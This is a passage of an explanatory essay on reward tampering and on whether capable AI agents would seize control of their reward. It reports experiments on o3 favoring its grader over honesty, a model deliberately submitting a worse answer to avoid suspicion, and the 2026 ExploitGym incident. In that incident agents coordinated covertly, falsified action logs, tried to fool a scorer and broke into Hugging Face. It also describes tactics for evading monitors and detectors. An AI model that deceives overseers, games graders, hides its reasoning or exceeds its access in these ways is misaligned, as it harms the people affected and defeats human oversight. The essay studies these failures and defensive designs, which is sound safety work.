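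Some models also realize that somebody is testing their motives. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward this. Anyone who saw only its answer would have concluded that it cared about users. GPT-5.5 likewise treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and submitted the code the user would prefer. We can't tell from that choice what it would have done if it had believed the conflict was real.

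### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues try to avoid these problems by changing a model's beliefs and checking whether its behavior changes too. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that describe a world in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

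The documents need to describe what both the grader and users want. If they described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might reasonably suppose that users wanted the same thing. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

Let R be the share of solutions that use a particular style. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

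where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The logarithm matters because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time has little room to become more common.

The researchers mostly used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and made the grader's preference conflict with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader as o3's training went on. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed on more realistic ones. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, for instance between users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' tendency to favor one side changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they read in the documents.

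A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. Some of the fictional documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, and others reversed the two.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finished tasks | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ (calculated from these rates) |
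|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw the documents, so it had already been acting as though finished tasks were what counted. The same pattern appeared on a task in which the model could falsify a regulatory report. A model like this behaves honestly when it believes its grader rewards honesty. The 9% could therefore be read as good news, though the model's honesty would be only as reliable as that belief.

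Reward-hacking training had a similar effect. The researchers applied their method to the two models that Redwood had trained to edit test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short problems rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than editing them. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also found, in Højmark and colleagues' summary, that rewarding a model for behavior its developers didn't intend can lead to misbehavior in situations unlike those in its training.

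The researchers first tested the method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it identified the right party in nearly every comparison. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. It could also mean that the documents about the grader were a little more persuasive. Such a bias might distort the size of any single gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. The evidence that the gap grew comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

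This is the best evidence so far about preference, because the late checkpoint changed its behavior when its beliefs about what the grader rewarded changed, which a collection of habits shouldn't do. But it doesn't establish the preference in Cohen's argument. In the promise experiment, the model earned the grader's approval by finishing the programming task, so it sacrificed honesty but not the task. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that sought approval only to protect some other aim would have given the same results.

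None of the models in these experiments meets Turner's conditions for a reward optimizer. Redwood's models come closest, because they learned through RL to interfere with their tests, but nobody gave them a clear choice between getting reward and doing the task. The o3 checkpoints faced a conflict between two parties but didn't try to alter the reward signal. The models that graded themselves inflated the signal, but only because the experiment let them set it.

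### Have any models tried to protect their control?

AI Safety Gridworlds includes an early example, in which an agent had to cross a cell that stopped it half the time. It could take a longer route to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored interruptions. Theory had predicted Rainbow's indifference, which depends on how its learning rule treats interrupted steps. Neither agent knew what an interruption was, but the results suggest that whether an agent learns to resist interruption can depend on its algorithm as well as its reward.

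Language models have hidden their cheating. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted something worse because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehavior, and that OpenAI's own incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide the evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

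The argument predicts concealment, among other things, but a model could also learn to conceal cheating simply because graders penalize the cheating they notice. METR was somewhat reassured that these models misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed systematic attempts to gain power.

Hiding a single bad answer is very different from defending a reward channel for years. The experiments could hardly have revealed such a defense, because none of them let a language model take control of its reward and then had someone try to take it back.

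## Do the AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026 bear the argument out?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were trying to cheat a scoring program, and in the process they gained control of computers that people later took back. Laboratory experiments on language models hadn't tested that combination, so the attack is worth comparing with the argument in detail.

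### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet.

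Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw gave no access to the flag. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated independently over six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, came up with the hypothetical model called Alex. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet. Hundreds of others began attacking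 Hugging Face the next day, and about 700 took part in all. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until July 20.

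### What were the agents after?

Within a few hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they had got the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI wasn't running it.

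The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI writes that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. They had an AI system analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents joined. The analysis allowed for an agent to have more than one motive.

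| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's source code, information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
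| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand or get at the scorer, and that about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. These figures are weak evidence because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and because the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The sample also misses the agents that started the attack. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them about an attack in which its own copies took part.

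Better evidence comes from what the agents already had. They could calculate their flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a ready-made solution. They thought they still needed a way to get past the scorer, and most of their messages in the day or so before the attack were about that. This makes the investigators' account more convincing than OpenAI's, at least for most of the agents. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also notes that an edit to the earlier account replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

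### Was the score a reward?

In the strict sense, it probably wasn't. OpenAI was measuring the models' abilities, so a pass would presumably not have changed their weights. Each agent also stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it never saw its score. As with the cheating that METR found in o3, the agents were trying to influence a number that brought them no reward.

But ExploitGym's scorer closely resembled the graders that do supply reward in training, and the agents treated its verdict as the thing to secure. If a similar scorer had been supplying reward, much of what they tried would have been reward tampering. They pursued three approaches:

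- replacing the program they had to attack with an easier one;
- falsifying the record of their actions;
- interfering with the grading itself.

The second is the equivalent of the shop agent's falsified accounts, and the third of its rewriting the program that passes on the score.

So the agents sought control of the score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for information that might help them get it. They never fooled the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, but they learned to make the record show a false result for a command. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain such entries, all apparently small trials. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless those logs and the transcripts are different records.

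### Experiments on the scorer

The agents' research on the scorer fits Cohen's first two assumptions well. They formed a detailed hypothesis about what their score depended on, then planned how to learn more. Because agents couldn't observe anything after submitting, some left behind small programs to report to the other agents when the scorer ran. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

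The agent that had proposed these programs later considered adding a trick that might help it pass. It estimated that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a greater than 20% chance of spoiling its submission, so it deleted the program. Cohen expects an advanced agent to weigh possible gains against possible losses in the same way.

Yet the agents never discovered that the check on their records did not exist. No agent could test this alone, because it would not receive another score. The group could have learned from one member's score, but the agents trying to send back a pass or fail had not clearly succeeded when most of the runs ended.

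### Resources and overseers

The agents gathered resources as the argument predicts, including credentials, internet access and the use of a computer that another company's customer was renting. But their interest in a resource seems to have depended on whether it might help with the test. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When others found no connection, it appeared to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. This behavior doesn't resemble Cohen's comet defense, in which extra security is always worth having.

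The agents also worked against the people responsible for them, mostly without thinking about those people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next move, but rarely about hiding from humans. Between three and six considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the message as social engineering, and the first complied. That restraint is odd during a mass break-in, and it is hard to explain if the agents judged every action by its effect on the score.

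When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents thought the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. One posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. If the argument is right, a far-sighted reward maximizer would have prepared for losing access. But these agents would receive at most one more score, so even a perfect reward maximizer in their place would have had no reason to defend anything after submitting.

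The events that followed might tell us the most about whether agents protect their control, but they have the least independent evidence. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. Control therefore outlasted the agents that first gained it, though possibly none of them intended this. OpenAI describes these events without giving the agents' reasons, and they fall outside the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate.

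### Agents that gave up their own scores

Some agents had aims that went beyond their own tasks. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Others tried experiments likely to end their own runs so that the rest could learn from the result. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

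An agent that counts only its own score should not do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. Counting only its own score, the agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain nothing. If it counts every agent's score equally, it still loses 0.02 but gains 2, a hundred times as much.

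The volunteers often sacrificed little, because many had already seen a calculated flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. This doesn't explain why they helped. Perhaps the agents, most of them copies of one model, treated a pass by any of them as a success. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that it had trained its models to collaborate, and they kept doing so in a setting where nobody had asked them to. Under either explanation, the agents still wanted the group to get a pass on the test. Wijk and colleagues report no sign of a longer-term aim, but they didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

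### Other ways to explain the attack

Four explanations don't assume that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. All four can be partly true, and they make somewhat different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Persistence at a task | Agents break more rules when tasks are harder and they have longer to work |
| Habits that training rewarded | Similar conduct appears in training, and agents repeat it even when it doesn't clearly help |
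| Imitation among agents | Agents that meet others who are attacking usually join in |
| Faulty isolation or instructions | Agents stay within bounds once developers close the gaps and state the limits |

The evidence for persistence is strong. Only 22% of the tasks were unsolved, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that an agent's chance of joining the board could rise with the amount of reasoning it did. But a reward maximizer would show the same pattern, because honest work on an impossible task gets no reward.

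Habit explains some of the agents' behavior that a desire for reward doesn't. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store and erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. New agents, which had no access to those messages, set up another message board within days. OpenAI notes that the new agents' model had trained while the first board existed. It also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. For example, one agent broke into the place where a hidden program was stored, copied the program into its answer and was rewarded. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

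The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, although they expected the scorer to read the rest of their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they might have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. Habit alone seems too simple an explanation for the behavior of agents that invented new experiments and estimated their risks, unless it was a general habit of investigating whatever decides the score, which is hard to distinguish from reward-seeking. OpenAI studied the training runs itself, and the independent investigation didn't cover them. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior.

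Imitation accounts for much of the attack's size. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in, many without a clear idea of how this would help them. One recognized that the attack was outside its task and continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But imitation can't explain the first attempts. In May, an agent working alone on a spreadsheet had already tried to break out to the internet because it couldn't reach a file it needed.

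Faulty isolation gave the agents their opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Misunderstood instructions explain the attacks much less well, since agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was out of bounds.

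Instructions may still affect how often models attack. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran them with the software and standing instructions from its products. Assuming the scorer stayed the same, a reward maximizer should have changed its behavior only if it took the instructions as a sign that it would be caught or penalized. The result is therefore better explained by a model whose behavior depends heavily on its setting than by one with a fixed desire for a high score. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating the experiment.

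### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments but were misconfigured.

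In these tests, hacking was the assigned task, and the faulty setup put real targets within reach. A model could therefore break into a real company by following instructions, without trying to find out how the scorer worked. The incidents support the argument much less than the attack on Hugging Face does. Poor isolation doesn't fully explain them, however. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three different models were involved, and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real.

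## Can an agent be built that has no reason to seize its reward?

The shop's owner could try locking up the keyboard, the memory and the program that passes on the score. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defenses. They look instead for agents that would gain nothing by tampering, however capable they became. Each such design drops a premise of the argument, for example that the agent values the incoming signal, looks far ahead, or always takes the plan it ranks highest.

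### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Ring and Orseau's agents calculate utility from what they observe, so a delusion box can raise it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) splits the calculation into two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then values the states of the world that the model describes. Hibbard compares this to watching a film. The film gives him false observations, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change what he believes about his dogs, whose happiness he cares about.

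In symbols, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where q is the model the agent has learned, z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q is the value of that possibility. A fake observation leaves the hidden states as they were, and the agent knows this because its model includes the box.

Hibbard describes a world with three true-or-false variables. They change by a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1% chance at each step of taking the opposite value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations. If it thinks the hidden variable is true with probability P, its best guess has an expected utility of P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. This stays close to 1 while the agent watches the world. If the agent overwrites its observations, it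 misses the unpredictable changes. As those changes accumulate, its expected utility drifts toward 0.5, the same as for a random guess, so it leaves its observations alone.

This proof depends on the element of chance. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had already learned the rule would neither gain nor lose anything by blinding itself. Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and hasn't proved the result for a broad class of agents.

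A more serious difficulty is that designers have to define the utility function before the agent has a model to apply it to. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to some structure in its model. In the shop, "the owner is satisfied" would have to match her state of mind and not the number she types, although the two nearly always agree. The matching procedure, rather than the agent, then determines the choice between the distal and proximal models. This is some improvement, because the agent no longer changes its goal after an experiment with a sheet of paper. But if the procedure picks the wrong structure, later rewards won't correct the mistake.

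In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his design needs an accurate model. He replies that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. His reply doesn't address an agent whose model is accurate but whose specification matches the wrong part of that model.

### Judging a new reward function by the present one

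Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has a reason to influence. An arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. For a standard RL agent, the diagram contains the chain

tonight's action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's reward.

An agent can want to change something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a causal chain from the agent's actions to its reward. If designers break every such chain that runs through the reward function, the agent has no instrumental reason to tamper with it. A causal diagram can't prove that a motive exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

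One way to remove an agent's reason to seize its reward is current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent choosing an action at time k maximizes the expected sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it scores each future state with the reward function in place when that state occurs. A current-reward-function optimizer instead maximizes the expected sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it scores every future state with the reward function it has at time k.

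Suppose that in the grid world of rocks and diamonds, the current reward function gives +1 for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock.

| Plan | Score by the function then in force | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the function alone and deliver one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Change both values to +1, then deliver one diamond and two rocks | 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The standard agent prefers to tamper, and the other one prefers to deliver the diamond.

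The same reasoning can lead an agent to protect a mistaken reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the grid in which the function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behavior will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because a future full of diamonds would be bad according to its current function.

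Designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as though it would always pursue its present function, even if somebody changes that function. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or seek the tiles that alter the function. It passes the user, who corrects the function, and it gathers diamonds. But for the same reason, the agent won't guard its function against accidents or vandals, so designers have to decide which danger worries them more.

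The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### Why false inputs need another remedy

Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and can use it to appear to be at its destination without going there. Even if the car judges the future by its present reward function, it still has a reason to exploit the bug, because that function gives full reward for appearing to have arrived.

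Their remedy, which builds on Hibbard's idea, computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A car that has exploited the bug correctly believes it is still in the garage, so it receives no reward for arriving.

This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent uses (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that it has arrived, and later training reverses the order of the two numbers. An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite belief. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent plan as though the way it now predicts the world will also stay the same, so it has no reason to interfere with how it predicts. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent with both remedies has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. Its designers still have to write a reward function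 that describes the task well.

These designs are easiest to apply to an agent whose program contains a model and a function for judging plans as separate parts. Developers of neural networks usually have neither part to work with, because training determines how the network chooses its actions, so other researchers have changed the training.

### Separating an action from its feedback

In ordinary RL, an action that corrupts the feedback also gets the credit for the corrupted feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method that breaks this link. At each step, the policy independently draws two actions. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates how good it would be to take the other, including its long-term effects. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely.

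Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor sends. The policy currently chooses each option half the time.

| Rated action | Average feedback if the agent also carries it out | Average feedback if the agent draws the two actions separately |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

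With separate draws, the agent still tampers half the time, but the extra 10 is as likely to go to honest work as to tampering. Honest work still rates 1 higher than tampering, so training gradually makes tampering rarer.

The proof holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to every action's rating. If an agent found a way to add 10 only to ratings of tampering, tampering would average 5 and honest work 1, and training would favor tampering again. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption don't meet this condition.

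They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. REALab stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
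| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval results are for policy-gradient training. An agent trained with a version of decoupled approval based on Q-learning, another standard RL method, tampered in 12% of episodes. The agent with the secure channel tampered in 6%, presumably by accident, since it had nothing to gain from the blocks. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than that.

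The penalty failed because the agent trained against its detector learned to evade it. The detector had caught 98% of episodes when Uesato and colleagues tried it on a separate standard agent. But the agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment made the supervisor's job unrealistically easy. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so it had good estimates of each action's long-term value. A shop owner would often have to guess that value. The reported figures also average only two training runs for each method.

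### Training that doesn't look ahead

Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered much less than standard agents, even without decoupling. They moved the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples but didn't go looking for them. Their training counted only immediate approval, so they weren't rewarded for setting up a later chance to tamper.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make this the basis of a training method for language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of adding up all the later rewards, the method uses

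value of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

Suppose the shop agent installs a program that will inflate its scores in a month. Ordinary training would strengthen that choice once the inflated scores arrived. MONA strengthens it only if the owner thinks, when she hears about it, that installing the program is a good idea. If she sees no particular benefit in the program, MONA doesn't strengthen the choice, even if she doesn't recognize the program as a trick.

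Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. One is a grid where the agent is meant to push a single block into a hole. A camera then sees the block and ends the episode, but an agent can earn a second reward by obstructing the camera first. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, while the fully myopic agent pushed in one block as intended.

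In another environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary RL, it learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers withheld.

In the third environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances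 favorably and cast doubt on identical finances when the applicant was English.

The ordinary model's accuracy rose above what was possible without knowing nationality, while the MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without it. Both models kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor couldn't tell them apart. The ordinary model also hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the concealment wasn't simply a response to the monitor. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

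MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did. Hidden signals about nationality returned, because approval again depended on what the signals achieved. The overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good, and accept that this judgement may be wrong.

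MONA also doesn't stop an agent from getting undeserved reward in a single step. A model could write a program that only lists the expected test answers, or mislead the overseer in one message. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval. If the shop agent could seize the keyboard in one step, MONA would not remove its motive to do so. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which may be hard with a very capable agent.

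Cohen's worry that a short-sighted agent might break its clock applies less to MONA, because the training program sets the horizon. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may acquire lasting aims from other parts of its training, and MONA wouldn't remove those.

The drawback is that an agent trained this way will rarely learn strategies its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players initially took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's expected future reward from each action, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

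### Not always taking the highest-ranked plan

In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, and they have concerns about all five.

An imitation learner predicts what a trusted person would do next and does it. It receives no reward, so it has none to seize. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that this is safe in theory because the person would take only safe actions, but an imperfect imitation might not be safe. Cohen mainly doubts whether developers would still want imitations of people once agents could outperform people.

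Demonstrations must also reach the learner through some channel. In REALab, imitation learners performed almost as well as the agent with secure rewards when their demonstrations arrived securely. They did much worse when the demonstrations passed through the movable blocks, though Uesato and colleagues attribute this largely to how they built the blocks.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, lets an agent do somewhat better than the people it learns from. The agent starts with a trusted range of actions, such as those of competent shopkeepers, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction, say 1%. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it was among the shopkeepers. If they tamper with their accounts in one decision in a million, the agent does so in at most one in 10,000.

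That limit applies to each decision, so the risk grows with use. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one attempt could reach 63%. Picking from the top 10% would reduce that chance to about 10%, but the agent would do its work less well. Farquhar and colleagues object that designers can't easily tell what fraction to allow or which range of actions to trust. They also object to penalizing a model for straying from human-like behavior, because the size of a departure doesn't show how dangerous it is.

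Cohen's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst plausible case, might avoid a new supplier for the same reason it avoids testing its reward. It could ask the owner before trying anything unfamiliar, but then it would learn only as fast as she could check its proposals.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a different kind of caution: training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. People could then pay a misaligned system not to rebel. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training this preference because many degrees of risk aversion would work and risk-averse choices are easy to reward accurately.

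The payment works best on systems whose rebellion would probably fail. Suppose a successful rebellion brings a million units and a failed one brings nothing. A system that values resources by their square root would accept 10,000 units not to rebel if its chance of success were below 10%, whereas one that values every unit equally would accept only below 1%. At an 80% chance of success, even the risk-averse system would want 640,000 units. People would also have to convince it that they would keep paying. The proposal may therefore help most with moderately capable agents and least with the sufficiently advanced ones in Cohen's argument.

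### Treating reward as evidence about a goal

An agent can learn from a reward signal without trying to increase it. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses its rewards to learn a utility function. They remove the incentive to wirehead by constraining the agent's actions. The constraint is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs and doesn't require the designers to list which actions count as wireheading.

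Assistance games extend inverse reinforcement learning to an agent and a person who act together. The agent tries to achieve the person's goal without knowing at first what it is. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for their other designs, such an agent's only incentive to influence the person's data is to make it more informative about that goal. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. It has no reason to fake the correction, because it would learn nothing about what the user wants from a message it wrote itself.

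Cohen worries that the agent might conclude that the person acted in order to produce the records it receives. Defenders can reply that designers give an assistance agent an account of how people's goals lead to their actions, and can leave that possibility out. But the agent never observes the person's true reward, so it can't use experience to correct a mistaken account. For instance, designers might assume that people usually choose the actions that best serve their goals, which doesn't describe data the agent has altered.

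Suppose the agent initially thinks the owner is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and its designers told it that she names her real preference 90% of the time. When it receives the message "rocks", it raises its probability that she wants rocks to 90%. If the agent has accidentally garbled the message, the probability should stay at 50%, but an agent whose designers never told it that messages can be garbled will still raise it to 90%.

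The incentive to learn more can also cause problems. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user about her preferences, or ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

They also describe an agent that pursues the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe routine, such as going to the user and waiting. It can learn from experience how people update reward functions, so its designers needn't supply a complete account of human behavior. But it may disregard a real correction that people would not have made if it had followed the routine.

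### Would developers choose these designs?

These designs count against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent would seize its reward. An agent could understand cameras and computers as well as Cohen's agent does, yet judge plans in a way that gives it no reason to control them. His conclusion therefore depends on choices that designers could avoid. But the theoretical results concern idealized agents, and the experiments involve agents far too weak to take over anything. Nobody has shown that any of these methods can produce an extremely capable agent with no motive to seize its reward.

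Developers also have a reason to prefer riskier methods, because MONA should earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, which Farquhar and colleagues expect almost by definition. In their programming experiment, a developer who compared the two models by measured reward would have chosen the one that wrote worse programs. The thorough tests favor MONA, but a developer who doesn't have them may never learn whether the higher score reflected better programs.

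In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could probably detect and fix their reward hacking. That advice looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face and the company was slow to trace the attack to them. OpenAI had trained most of these agents to be persistent, which suggests how much developers value agents that keep working toward a distant result.

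In *Science* in April 2024, Cohen and colleagues argued that long-term planning agents in general, not only those that use RL, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They proposed a ban on building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, rather than leaving the choice to developers. They also called for strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and for mandatory reporting to help prevent unlawful development.

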